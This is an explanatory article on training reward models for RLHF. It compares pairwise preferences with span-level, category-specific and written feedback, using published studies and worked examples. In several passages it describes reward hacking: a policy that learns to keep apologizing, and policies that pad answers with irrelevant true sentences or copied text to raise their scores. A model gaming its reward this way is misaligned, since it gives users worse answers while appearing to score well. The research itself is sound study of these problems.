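# Span-level, category-specific and written feedback as alternatives to pairwise preferences for training reward models

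## What a pairwise preference tells a reward model and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it after training the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text and fine-tuning it on good answers that people have written. RLHF needs far more judgements than people could supply, so developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those judgements and use its predictions instead. The language model being trained is called the policy.

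In most RLHF, annotators give pairwise preferences by reading two answers to the same prompt and picking the better one. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) calls this "just a very limited way to provide feedback", given how many ways people have of telling each other what they want. Researchers have therefore tried richer labels, such as marks on the false sentences of an answer or written comments on it. These labels might make a reward model more accurate or harder for the policy to game, but the improvement might be too small to justify the extra work.

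### How comparisons train a policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the policy generates two or more answers to each of many prompts and annotators compare them. Picking the better of two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. It is also often easier than scoring answers consistently, as *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) points out. A common variant samples several answers and pairs the best with the worst or with a random one of the others.

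The developers then fit the reward model. Usually they take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single number, the score r. What ties the scores to the comparisons is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, and the formula gives about 0.73, so the prediction is that annotators will choose A some 73 times in 100. A gap of 0 gives 0.5 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. A reward model fitted in this way is a Bradley-Terry model. Its training loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's actual choice:

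loss = −log [1 / (1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))]

When the reward model scores answer A 1 point above answer B, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the model's scores to reduce the average loss. The loss depends only on the gap between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would fit as well as 2 and 1. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt, and a high score alone doesn't show that an answer is good.

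In the last step the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it maximizes has two parts:

average score − τ × drift from the starting model

Drift here is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities for its answers have moved from the starting model's, and τ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy can start producing answers unlike any that the annotators compared, for which the scores are least reliable. Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy further. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers and the user gets the one with the highest score.

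### One bit, and no reasons

Suppose the prompt asks why water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude. Answer A reads: "Air pressure is lower at high altitude, so water's vapour pressure matches it at a lower temperature. On the summit of Everest, water boils at 105 °C. Climbers first reached that summit in 1953." The explanation is right, the temperature is wrong (the true figure is about 70 °C), and the date is correct but irrelevant. Answer B reads: "Water boils at a lower temperature the higher you go. On the summit of Everest it boils at about 70 °C, so food takes longer to cook." Everything in B is correct, but it doesn't answer the question because it never mentions pressure.

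An annotator's choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, and often less. If annotators choose B 73% of the time, learning which option one of them chose provides about 0.84 bits on average. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), a study of teaching robots, criticizes pairwise comparisons because a person has to watch two whole movements to provide so little information.

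The label also doesn't record why the annotator rejected A. The annotator may have objected to the false temperature or the climbing history, or may have liked the remark about cooking. They may even have thought A's explanation was much better but refused to reward a falsehood. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) lists the strength of a preference and the reasons behind it among the things that comparisons omit. In some labelling schemes, annotators also rate how much better the winner is, which recovers the strength but not the reasons. The Bradley-Terry loss has one term for the pair, so it pushes down the score of answer A as a whole, and the label doesn't show that A's sentence about pressure is correct.

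With enough pairs, a reward model can infer some of the reasons behind the preferences. If answers with false figures keep losing to otherwise similar answers, the model can learn that pattern. But it can learn any other pattern in the same way. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier counts in which the longer answer was chosen in 56–63% of pairs across open preference datasets. In reward models trained on such data, that mild imbalance became a strong link between length and score.

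### The alternatives to a comparison

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar question to argue for richer labels. In its example, a policy writes a false sentence about boiling at altitude and then a true one. A preference-based reward model gives the whole answer −0.35. The paper's alternative gives the false sentence −0.5 and the true one +0.5 for factual accuracy, with separate rewards for relevance and completeness.

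The table shows what an annotator might record about answers A and B in each of the main formats. The scores are invented.

| Format | What the annotator records |
|---|---|
| Pairwise preference | B is better than A. |
| Span labels | A, second sentence: false. A, third sentence: irrelevant. B, whole answer: information missing. |
| Category scores, 1 to 5 | A: accuracy 2, relevance 3, completeness 5. B: accuracy 5, relevance 5, completeness 2. |
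| Comment | "A explains the cause, but the Everest temperature is wrong and the climbing date is off the subject." |
| Correction | A rewritten: the sentence on pressure stays, 105 °C becomes about 70 °C, and the sentence on 1953 goes. |
| Yes-or-no criteria | Names air pressure as the cause: A yes, B no. Gives no false temperature: A no, B yes. Keeps to the question: A no, B yes. |

In *RLHF-Blender*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) sort feedback into more abstract types: evaluative (a score), comparative, corrective, demonstrative (the person shows the right behaviour from scratch) and descriptive (a remark about features). They also note that a correction can be converted into a comparison in which the corrected version is preferred. This is convenient for training but discards much of what the annotator wrote.

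Span labels and written feedback can carry more information than a pairwise preference. If each of A's three sentences can be fine, false or irrelevant, one answer has 27 possible sets of span labels, which can carry up to 4.75 bits. Free text has no such limit. *LILO* (2025), which studies how to optimize designs for a decision-maker rather than how to train language models, found cases where a single written message was more useful than 8 to 16 comparisons. The advantage was greatest at the start, when there was little other feedback. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to equate the effort of writing a message with that of making a comparison.

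A written comment can carry more information than a pairwise preference and still be hard to use. A policy needs a number to maximize, so the comment in the table has to be converted into one. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that language conveys a lot of information per evaluation, but describes capturing it in a reward model as a hard inverse problem, since people speak imprecisely and use language differently across cultures.

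A different problem with criteria and category scores is that someone has to choose their weights. If the three criteria in the table have weights of 3, 3 and 1, B wins by 4 points to 3. If the weight on naming air pressure is raised to 5, A wins by 5 to 4. An annotator who gives a pairwise preference has already done this weighing while looking at the actual answers. This seems to me an advantage of comparisons that tends to be left out of arguments for richer labels.

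### What reward-model benchmarks measure

Reward models are usually tested on pairs of answers that were not used in training. The model scores both answers, and it gets the pair right if the better answer has the higher score, however small the gap. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. For years researchers used pairs held back from their own training data, but *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators disagree so often that accuracy on those sets reaches at most 60–70%. The benchmark instead uses pairs in which one answer is better for a reason that people can check, such as a bug or a wrong fact. It has 358 ordinary chat prompts, 456 harder ones with trick questions and near misses, 740 on safety, and 1,431 on reasoning, which compare correct code or mathematics with incorrect versions.

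*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models favor style over correctness. Each of its 1,327 prompts has a correct and an incorrect answer, and each answer comes in three versions: short, long, and long with formatting. This makes nine pairings of correct and incorrect answers per prompt. The correct answer has the more elaborate style on the Easy split, the styles match on the Normal split, and the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style on the Hard split. In one example, about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct answer, 4.47 to a copy made false by replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the false answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores imply a probability of about 54% that people would choose the long false answer over the correct one.

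In 2024 a leading reward model scored 46.6% on the Hard split, worse than guessing. Wang and colleagues reproduce newer scores, including 93.5% on the Hard split and 96.0% overall for a model from the *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) series. Its developers trained it on preference pairs, drawing on a collection of 40 million, of which they had curated 26 million. So comparisons can teach a reward model to look past style if there are enough of them and they are carefully filtered. Richer labels have to improve on that result or match it with far less data.

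### Why accuracy is not enough

Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of giving better answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which a reward model had started giving high scores to answers containing apologies, the policy kept apologizing, and the training run collapsed. Over-optimization is the stage of training at which the reward keeps rising while independently judged quality falls.

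More comparisons push that stage back, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the quality a policy can gain, which grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Where data is the bottleneck, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would raise the limit by about 9%. The proof is not quite an argument for richer labels, because the limit depends on how many answers the annotators have seen, and exact scores for those same answers would not raise it. The proof also treats the quality of each answer as independent of every other, whereas the hope for span labels is that what a reward model learns from one false sentence will carry over to answers nobody has labelled.

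A benchmark can miss the errors that matter most here, because it averages over a fixed set of answers, while optimizing a policy favors answers with high scores. Suppose a reward model is accurate except that it scores one answer in a thousand far too high. These errors would barely change its accuracy on a test of a few thousand pairs, but best-of-N sampling with N at 1,000 would return one of the overscored answers about 63% of the time.

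*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well benchmark scores predict results in use. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer among four, so guessing gives 25%. Across 113 reward models, the scores correlated closely with the results of best-of-16 sampling, at 0.87. In reinforcement learning, however, reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, and some of the top scorers helped little because they came from a different base model than the policy. These results show that a reward model with a higher score does not necessarily produce a better policy, though the experiment measured the quality of the finished policies and not reward hacking itself.

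Each format should therefore be judged both on whether it makes the reward model more accurate on held-out pairs and on whether answer quality holds up when a policy is trained hard against that model, since a format can do well on one and badly on the other. A reward model trained on span labels for false statements might catch the 105 °C in answer A far more reliably than a Bradley-Terry model does, and so gain accuracy. But a policy trained against it alone could most safely avoid penalties by stating almost nothing. By contrast, a criterion based only on whether an answer names air pressure as the cause cannot rank two answers that both do so, but extra length and apologies don't change the score. A policy would have to find some other trick to exploit it, such as working the words "air pressure" into everything it writes.

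## Designing the labelling task for spans and error types

Developers have to decide which errors count, how much text a mark should cover, and what else to ask annotators for. Two studies that trained language models on span labels made different choices on nearly all of these points. Wu and colleagues wanted labels to train a separate reward model for each type of error. Workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk checked short answers to factual questions against passages from Wikipedia. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) wanted feedback that a language model could use to rewrite its own answers. Their annotators read pairs of long answers to demanding questions about a document, such as a news story or a research paper, and marked what they liked and disliked.

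### Which error types to use

Wu and colleagues used three error types: text that is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent; facts that are wrong or that the source passages don't support; and missing information. The workers chose from a longer list, with five types for spans alone. The researchers later merged these five into two, according to whether a reader needs the passages to spot the error. Starting with fine labels is sensible because developers can merge them later but can't split coarse ones. The researchers could also see from the fine labels that incoherence made up only about 1% of the errors, too few to justify a separate reward model.

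CH-Wang and colleagues based their feedback categories on annotators' own comments. In a pilot, three annotators highlighted passages in 100 answers and wrote a brief reason for each highlight. The researchers sorted these reasons into 20 likes and 19 dislikes, which later annotators used as tick boxes. The dislikes range from factual errors and misrepresented sources to wordiness, one-sidedness and simple disagreement. A list made this way covers complaints that a designer might not foresee, but its entries overlap. For example, an annotator who finds a paragraph empty could tick that it adds nothing useful, that it feels generic or that it lacks depth. Annotators ticked an average of 3.8 boxes per span.

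Long lists of error types have drawbacks, and the best evidence of them comes from machine translation, where evaluators have marked error spans for years. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), they give each error a category and a severity. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) measured how well human annotators' marks matched, using an F1 score from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). The score was 0.37 for mistranslations, the most common category, but 0.14 for spelling and 0.04 for currency formats. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) dropped the categories and kept only the severities, which cut the median time per paragraph from 38 to 29 seconds. Some of that saving may come from differences between annotators, since a different group used each scheme. A developer who wants category-specific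 reward models can't drop the categories, so the practical choice is to keep the list short.

### How much text a mark covers

Answer A in the previous section contains the false sentence "On the summit of Everest, water boils at 105 °C." One annotator might mark only "105 °C" (6 characters) and another the whole sentence (48 characters). They agree about the error, but their marks overlap by only 6 characters, which gives a character-level F1 of 2 × 6 / (6 + 48), or 0.22.

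Wu and colleagues told workers to make each span as short as possible, with one piece of information in it. Workers seldom chose the same boundaries, so the researchers transferred the marks to fixed segments, which are sub-sentences (stretches between commas or semicolons) for relevance and sentences for facts. A segment gets the label "has error" if any marked span overlaps it. Missing information has no location, so that label applies to the whole answer. The researchers also discarded relevance spans of fewer than five words, because most of them carried little information or came from workers being very strict.

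CH-Wang and colleagues asked annotators to imagine pointing out a good or bad passage to someone who had to check it quickly. The resulting spans averaged about 79 words (some 115,000 words in 1,448 spans), while an entire reference answer in Wu's data averages about 65. Loose boundaries do less harm here than in Wu's protocol, because the model that rewrites the passage also gets the reasons for the highlight and may edit outside the span. In Wu's protocol, the boundaries determine which segments a reward model learns to penalize.

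Short spans are safer when the right length is unclear. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, had workers mark the smallest span containing a problem, since researchers can widen a span later but can't narrow it.

### Overlaps, good spans and reasons

In Wu's protocol a span can have only one error type, and irrelevance takes priority over falsehood. If answer A had dated the first ascent of Everest to 1963, for example, the sentence would be both irrelevant and false, but a worker would mark it only as irrelevant. Because a sentence marked irrelevant may also be false, the researchers left these sentences out when they trained the reward model for facts.

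CH-Wang and colleagues encouraged annotators to mark overlapping spans. An annotator could mark the same words with both a like and a dislike, for instance to approve of the content but not the style. A language model can read both remarks before it rewrites the passage, but a classifier would need separate labels for content and style to use them.

Annotators who were asked to mark both the spans they liked and the spans they disliked marked only 0.5 liked spans per answer, compared with 4.7 disliked ones. Wu and colleagues didn't ask for liked spans and treated unmarked segments as free of errors. But text can also go unmarked because the annotator missed a problem or didn't think it worth reporting. A developer who needs positive labels would probably do better to ask annotators to judge every sentence than to ask them to highlight what they like.

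Both protocols required annotators to give some kind of reason. Wu's workers had to identify the sentence in the passages that contradicted a false statement, or the earlier text that a repetition repeated. They then corrected the answer with as few edits as possible. These steps forced workers to check the claim, and the corrections also supplied training data for the completeness reward model. CH-Wang's annotators ticked boxes and could add a comment.

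### One annotator or several

Wu and colleagues focused on selecting workers carefully. They reviewed about 70 submissions to a qualifying test and chose 15 workers. One worker labelled each answer, and a second labelled 300 of the answers to measure agreement. In CH-Wang's study, all four annotators labelled a shared set of 100 items for the same purpose, but each rewrite used only one person's feedback, so the rewriting model did not receive conflicting requests from different annotators.

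Dou and colleagues had ten workers mark every paragraph and combined their marks, because pilots had shown that each worker found only some of the problems. At $3.50 per worker, labelling a paragraph of 80 to 145 tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $35. The 41,000 spans collected cost roughly $1.10 each.

### How far annotators agree

Wu's workers agreed on whether a sub-sentence had a relevance error 83% of the time, on whether a sentence had a factual error 92% of the time, and on whether the answer was complete 85% of the time. Some of this agreement is luck. A statistic called kappa removes it:

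kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

About 48% of the sub-sentences in the training data had a relevance error, so two workers labelling at random at that rate would agree about half the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of about 0.66. The same correction gives about 0.6 for the completeness labels, where workers judged 75% of answers incomplete.

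CH-Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.47 for which answer was better overall, but negligible agreement on exact spans and the reasons for marking them. Much of the contrast with Wu's figures comes from how agreement was measured, since Wu's workers didn't agree on exact boundaries either. The tasks also differed, because Wu's workers had passages and a human-written reference answer to check against, while CH-Wang's annotators were recording their own likes and dislikes.

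Trained professionals also disagree about which spans to mark. Almaghout and colleagues found an F1 of 0.51 between human annotators marking translations, even when a single shared character counted as a match. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of people marking errors in summaries reached 0.28 to 0.34 when only the spans had to overlap, and 0.11 to 0.20 when the error type also had to match.

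### Noise or incomplete lists

These figures may mean that span labels are noisy. If two careful people mark different errors in the same answer, some of the marks may be close to arbitrary, and a reward model trained on them will learn arbitrary penalties. CH-Wang and colleagues interpret their result differently. Nobody asked their annotators to list every flaw, so two people could mark different passages and each accept the other's marks as reasonable. On that view, the lists are incomplete but compatible, and the differences between them are useful information about what people want.

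The two readings call for opposite ways of merging the annotators' marks. Suppose each of ten annotators independently has a 30% chance of noticing a given error. Keeping every mark would catch the error 97% of the time, while requiring a majority would catch it only 5% of the time. But if many of the marks are mistakes, keeping every mark keeps all of those mistakes too, so a majority vote is better.

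Researchers can tell the readings apart by showing annotators someone else's marks and seeing which ones they delete. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) did this with professional translators in *MQM Re-Annotation*, though CH-Wang and colleagues did not. Each translator received a translation with errors already marked and could delete, change or add marks. The translators did not know who had made the original marks. The researchers also planted false marks on randomly chosen words in one document per language pair. The ranges below cover Chinese to English and English to German.

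| Marks shown to the translator | Deleted | Changed | Kept as they were | New marks, as a share of those shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own, from earlier | 10–11% | 6–8% | 81–83% | 30–41% |
| Another translator's | 21–25% | 12–13% | 62–67% | 55–59% |
| Planted at random | 71–82% | 4–5% | 13–25% | not reported |

Translators deleted far fewer of a colleague's marks than of the planted ones, and they added many of their own. This mostly supports the view that the lists are incomplete. If translators keep a colleague's correct marks as often as their own, and a colleague's mistaken marks as often as planted ones, then roughly four fifths of the colleague's marks were correct. The true share may be lower, because a colleague's mistaken marks are probably more plausible than marks on random words.

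Other results complicate CH-Wang's further claim that the variety reflects the breadth of human preferences. When Kocmi and colleagues had the same people repeat their MQM annotations two months later, only 29% of the errors overlapped with an error the same person had marked in the other round. Differences in taste between people can't explain that, and which flaws an annotator marks seems to depend a good deal on what they happen to notice that day.

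Whether disagreement between workers reflects missed errors or noise also depends on the error type. Dou and colleagues compared each worker's marks with the combined marks of the other nine. Of the text that one worker marked as redundant, 88% was also marked redundant by the others, but the worker found only 35% of what the others marked. This is consistent with workers marking real errors but missing many of them. For violations of common sense, the figures were 17% and 2%, which looks much more like noise, or at least like workers understanding the category differently.

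If the lists of errors are incomplete, the "no error" labels are the least trustworthy. Almaghout and colleagues found an F1 of only 0.10 between annotators on which translations were free of errors. Most of those translations were several paragraphs long, so there was nearly always some small flaw to find. The problem is smaller with segments as short as Wu's, but a reward model's training data will still include some missed errors as examples of good text.

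### What the labels cost

Two teams conclude that richer labels take little or no extra time, but they made different comparisons. Wu and colleagues compared span labels with preferences, and report that each took a worker about 6 minutes per question, at $1.65. CH-Wang and colleagues report that adding spans and reasons to an overall preference raised the time per pair of answers from 419 to 455 seconds.

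Wu's comparison holds the questions, workers and time constant, but not the amount of reading. In 6 minutes a worker either marked and corrected one answer or compared four answers with one another, giving six pairs. A developer who needed only one comparison per question could have shown two answers instead of four, and would presumably have paid less. In CH-Wang's comparison the annotators read the same number of answers and chose a winner under both protocols. The extra 36 seconds are therefore the time it takes to add spans to a comparison that the developer is already collecting, and don't show how long span labelling would take without one.

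The table gives the time and money spent per training item. The figures for Wu's study are the time and money divided by the 14,981 pairs left after removing ties, or by the 20,449 labelled sub-sentences and sentences, from 2,835 questions. The figures for CH-Wang's study use Wu's wage of $16.50 an hour.

| Protocol | Annotator's work | Items for training | Time per item | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
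| Wu, preferences | Compare four answers | 5.3 pairs | 68 seconds | $0.31 |
| Wu, spans | Mark and correct one answer | 7.2 labelled segments | 50 seconds | $0.23 |
| CH-Wang, preference only | Compare two answers | 1 pair | 419 seconds | $1.92 |
| CH-Wang, full protocol | Compare two answers and mark spans in both | 10.4 pairs | 44 seconds | $0.20 |

Of the 10.4 pairs, one is the annotator's own comparison and the other 9.4 are synthetic. For each disliked span, a language model rewrites the passage, and the version after the edit counts as better than the version before it. In Wu's study, the researchers also used the corrections to rank other sampled answers by completeness, which yielded 6,821 further pairs and brings the cost per item down to $0.17.

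Span labels are cheaper in both studies by this count, but the items are not equally valuable. About 56% of Wu's segment labels are "no error", which workers gave by marking nothing. If only the segments with an error count, each costs $0.52, more than a preference. The preferences also overlap, because each set of six compares the same four answers. Four answers can be ordered in only 24 ways, so a consistent ranking without ties carries at most 4.6 bits, not 6. CH-Wang and colleagues warn against simply counting pairs, and a model they trained on about one edit per answer did nearly as well as one trained on all the edits.

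The 36 seconds are also too short for an annotator to highlight about ten passages and tick some forty boxes, so the marking probably replaced part of the thinking that annotators otherwise did before choosing a winner. CH-Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that people comparing long answers already work out their reasons silently. If so, the low overhead depends on the comparison being hard. For two short answers that a reader can compare in 20 seconds, span marking could easily double the time.

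Annotators can also spend less time per label without saving much time overall. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), GPT-4 marked likely errors before the annotators started. Time per error span fell from 71 to 31 seconds, but time per segment fell only from 58 to 52 seconds, because the finished annotations contained over three times as many spans. Annotators also agreed more, partly because they all started from the same suggestions. They did not accept these blindly. When the researchers garbled part of a translation and the AI left it unmarked, annotators with AI help marked it 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those working alone.

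### Splitting answers into claims

Developers can also keep the pairwise preference and make the comparison easier. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface in which GPT-4 splits each answer into claims that each contain one piece of information. A second model scores each claim's relevance to the conversation, and the interface shows less relevant claims in paler grey. Lines labelled with a keyword connect similar claims in the two answers. The annotator can still open the full text before choosing the more helpful answer.

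In the main experiment, 160 people each made five comparisons with this interface and five with plain text. With the claims, they chose the right answer 66.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% without, and took 18 seconds longer on average. Among the 138 participants who were not always fully certain of their choices, the gain was 6.4 percentage points. If annotators with plain text made independent mistakes, a majority vote of three would be right 67% of the time, so the interface achieved roughly the same gain without paying two more people.

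An answer counted as right if it matched the label in HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences, so the experiment measured agreement with earlier annotators on ten chosen comparisons. A follow-up with 36 people tested which interface features matter. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the lines between claims and about 63% without the shading. Each version received only 108 judgements, so the difference between 66.7% and 65.7% is a single judgement.

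Shi and colleagues don't recommend the interface for judging tone, style or coherence, because a list of claims doesn't preserve them. One participant warned that people might analyse the claims and never read the answer as a whole. Which claims the language model emphasizes could also bias the result.

Shi (2026) notes in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* that DxHF still outputs a binary preference, although annotators examine the answers claim by claim. If they also marked each claim as true, false or irrelevant, they would produce labels close to Wu's without having to decide where a span begins and ends. The 18 seconds don't include time for this marking, and an error in how GPT-4 splits the text would become an error in the labels.

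## Training one reward model per error type and combining their scores

Wu and colleagues used their span labels to train three reward models, for relevance, factuality and completeness, and then trained a policy on the weighted sum of the three scores. The policy receives a penalty at the end of each false sentence, instead of one score for the whole answer. But developers have to decide how much weight to give each kind of error. Much of the later research on rewards with several categories is about how to choose these weights.

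### How the labels become a reward

The policy was T5-large, a small language model that the researchers had fine-tuned on 1,000 human-written answers. A program cut each of its answers into sentences for the factuality model and into sub-sentences for the relevance model. Both reward models are classifiers built by adding an output layer to Longformer, a language model that can read long texts. The input has a marker before each segment, where the classifier predicts whether that segment contains an error. Both models read the question and the answer, and the factuality model also reads the source passages.

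For each segment, the policy receives a reward of +1 at the last token if the classifier predicts "no error" and −1 if it predicts "has error", however confident the classifier is.

The completeness model gives one score for the whole answer. The researchers trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of answers, which they built without asking people to compare them. They matched each sub-sentence of a worker's corrected answer to the most similar sentence in the passages, which gave them a list of the passage sentences that a good answer draws on. They made the same kind of list for four answers sampled from the policy, then paired the answers according to how well their lists matched the corrected answer's list. When the researchers checked 50 of the matched sentences by hand, over 90% were right.

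The reward for each token combines the three models with the drift penalty from ordinary RLHF:

reward at token t = Σₖ wₖ × Rₖ(t) − τ × log [P(t) / P₀(t)]

Here k runs over the three reward models, and wₖ is the weight of model k. Rₖ(t) is that model's score for a segment if one ends at token t, and 0 otherwise. P(t) is the probability that the policy gives to the token, and P₀(t) is the probability that the starting model gives it. Wu and colleagues set the weights at 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. Over a whole answer, the rewards add up to:

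total = 0.3 × (sum of relevance scores) + 0.5 × (sum of factuality scores) + 0.3 × completeness − τ × drift

The researchers trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm. PPO uses an additional model to predict the remaining reward at each point in an answer. If the actual reward is lower than predicted, PPO makes the preceding tokens less likely. With the settings in this study, this effect shrinks by about 5% with each token further back, so most of the penalty for a false sentence falls on that sentence. In ordinary RLHF, the only score comes at the last token, so it takes many answers to learn which parts the reward model penalizes. Using three reward models instead of one added only about 1% to the training time.

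### What answer A would score

Suppose each sentence of answer A, the one about boiling water at altitude, counts as one sub-sentence, the classifiers make no mistakes, and the completeness model scores the answer 0.2. The table leaves out the drift penalty and PPO's discounting.

| Part of answer A | Relevance | Factuality | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower air pressure is the cause | +1 | +1 | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
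| Water boils at 105 °C on Everest | +1 | −1 | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 |
| Climbers first reached the summit in 1953 | −1 | +1 | −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2 |
| Completeness of the whole answer | | | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
| Total | | | 0.86 |

Deleting the sentence about 1953 would improve the answer, but the total would fall to 0.66. The sentence loses 0.3 for being irrelevant and gains 0.5 for being true, so the policy can raise its reward by adding true but irrelevant sentences. These figures are calculated from the published formula, and Wu and colleagues did not measure them. The factuality model might not give the sentence +1, because its training data excluded sentences that workers had marked only as irrelevant. The model also treats claims as errors if the passages don't support them, so the padding least likely to be penalized is text copied from the passages.

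The incentive also depends on how finely the program cuts the text. A true but irrelevant sentence with n sub-sentences contributes 0.5 − 0.3n, which is positive only if n is 1. The program cuts at commas and semicolons, so "Climbers first reached that summit in 1953, after several failed attempts" would contribute −0.1 instead of 0.2. In relevant text, each extra comma adds a sub-sentence and another 0.3. The program would in fact cut each of A's first two sentences at its comma, which raises the total to 1.46, but deleting the sentence about 1953 would still lower it by 0.2.

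Averaging the scores within each category, instead of adding them up, would remove this reason to pad. Answer A would then score 0.33, and cutting the sentence about 1953 would raise its score to 0.36. But averaging would also give a single safe sentence the same relevance and factuality scores as a long, flawless explanation, so only the completeness model would reward detail.

### Results on toxicity and long answers

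The experiments, from 2023, used models that were small even then. The first tested dense reward with only one category, toxicity. The researchers trained GPT-2 to continue prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, using Perspective, an existing toxicity detector, as the reward model. One policy received a score for the whole text at its end. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the amount by which the sentence lowered Perspective's toxicity score (negative if the score rose). Apart from a constant, these rewards add up to the score for the whole text, so both policies had the same quantity to maximize but differed in when they received it.

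For each prompt, the researchers sampled four continuations and recorded the toxicity of the worst one. The average was 0.192 for the original GPT-2, 0.130 after training on the whole-text reward and 0.081 after training on sentence rewards. With sentence rewards, toxicity also fell in fewer training steps and the text was more fluent. This is good evidence that dense reward speeds up learning, especially as the texts were at most 48 tokens long and so contained only a few sentences. But Perspective supplied both the reward and the test score, so people might not see the same improvement.

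Annotators compared long answers to 200 factual test questions from two policies, one trained on span labels and the other on pairwise preferences. They rated the overall quality of the span-trained policy's answer better on 61 questions (30.5%), worse on 49 (24.5%) and tied on the remaining 45%. If the two policies were equally good, a gap between wins and losses at least this large would still occur nearly 30% of the time.

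The evidence is stronger for particular kinds of error. The span-trained policy's answers were more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%, and they contained fewer false and fewer irrelevant segments. Training on preferences also reduced false statements, but it made irrelevant and repetitive text more common than before RLHF. The span-trained policy also gave more factual and more complete answers than a model fine-tuned on human-written answers to all the training questions. Writing each of those human answers takes about 15 minutes, more than twice as long as span labelling.

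### How the three rewards compete

Wu and colleagues then varied the weight on relevance and kept the other two weights fixed. The table compares their results with the reward the formula gives a true but irrelevant sentence. The percentages are the shares of segments in which the reward models themselves found no error. The paper doesn't give the unit of length, which is probably tokens.

| Relevance weight | Reward for padding with 1, 2 or 3 sub-sentences | Average length | Relevant | Factual |
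|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.1, −0.3, −0.7 | 75 | 63.7% | 76.0% |
| 0.3 | +0.2, −0.1, −0.4 | 99 | 51.3% | 81.6% |
| 0.2 | +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 | 110 | 42.5% | 86.0% |

As expected from the arithmetic, the answers became longer when padding earned more reward. Wu and colleagues present this as an advantage, because developers can adjust the weights for users who want brief or detailed answers. Users who want brief answers presumably still want reliable ones, but the higher relevance weight that shortened the answers also made them less factual, because the policy copied less from the passages and relied more on its own guesses.

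The researchers also trained policies with one of the three reward models removed. These results come from a different set of questions, so the first row differs slightly from the middle row above.

| Reward models used | Average length | Relevant | Factual | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 102 | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 |
| Without relevance | 179 | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 |
| Without factuality | 78 | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 |
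| Without completeness | 94 | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 |

Without the relevance model, every true sentence earned 0.5 with no offsetting penalty, and the policy copied long stretches of the passages. When asked how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that capsized in 2012, the policy recounted the accident and salvage operation and twice gave the total cost as about $2 billion. Without the factuality model, the policy replied in one sentence that raising the ship had cost about $2 billion, but in the passage that figure also covers compensation for the victims, towing and scrapping.

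The rewards also competed during training. The relevance reward rose quickly for about 250 steps and then declined, while the completeness reward fell at first and then recovered. Some of this conflict is unavoidable, since some readers need background that others find irrelevant. The weights determine how the policy balances the rewards, and Wu and colleagues tried many combinations before choosing one that let all three rewards rise. That is a sensible way to get training to work, but it doesn't measure how much more a false sentence bothers readers than an irrelevant one.

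### Whether separate reward models are more accurate

The completeness model chose the more complete answer in 70.9% of held-out pairs. The preference model chose the answer people preferred in only 57.2%, not far above guessing. Wu and colleagues say this helps confirm that overall quality is more ambiguous and subjective than any one kind of error.

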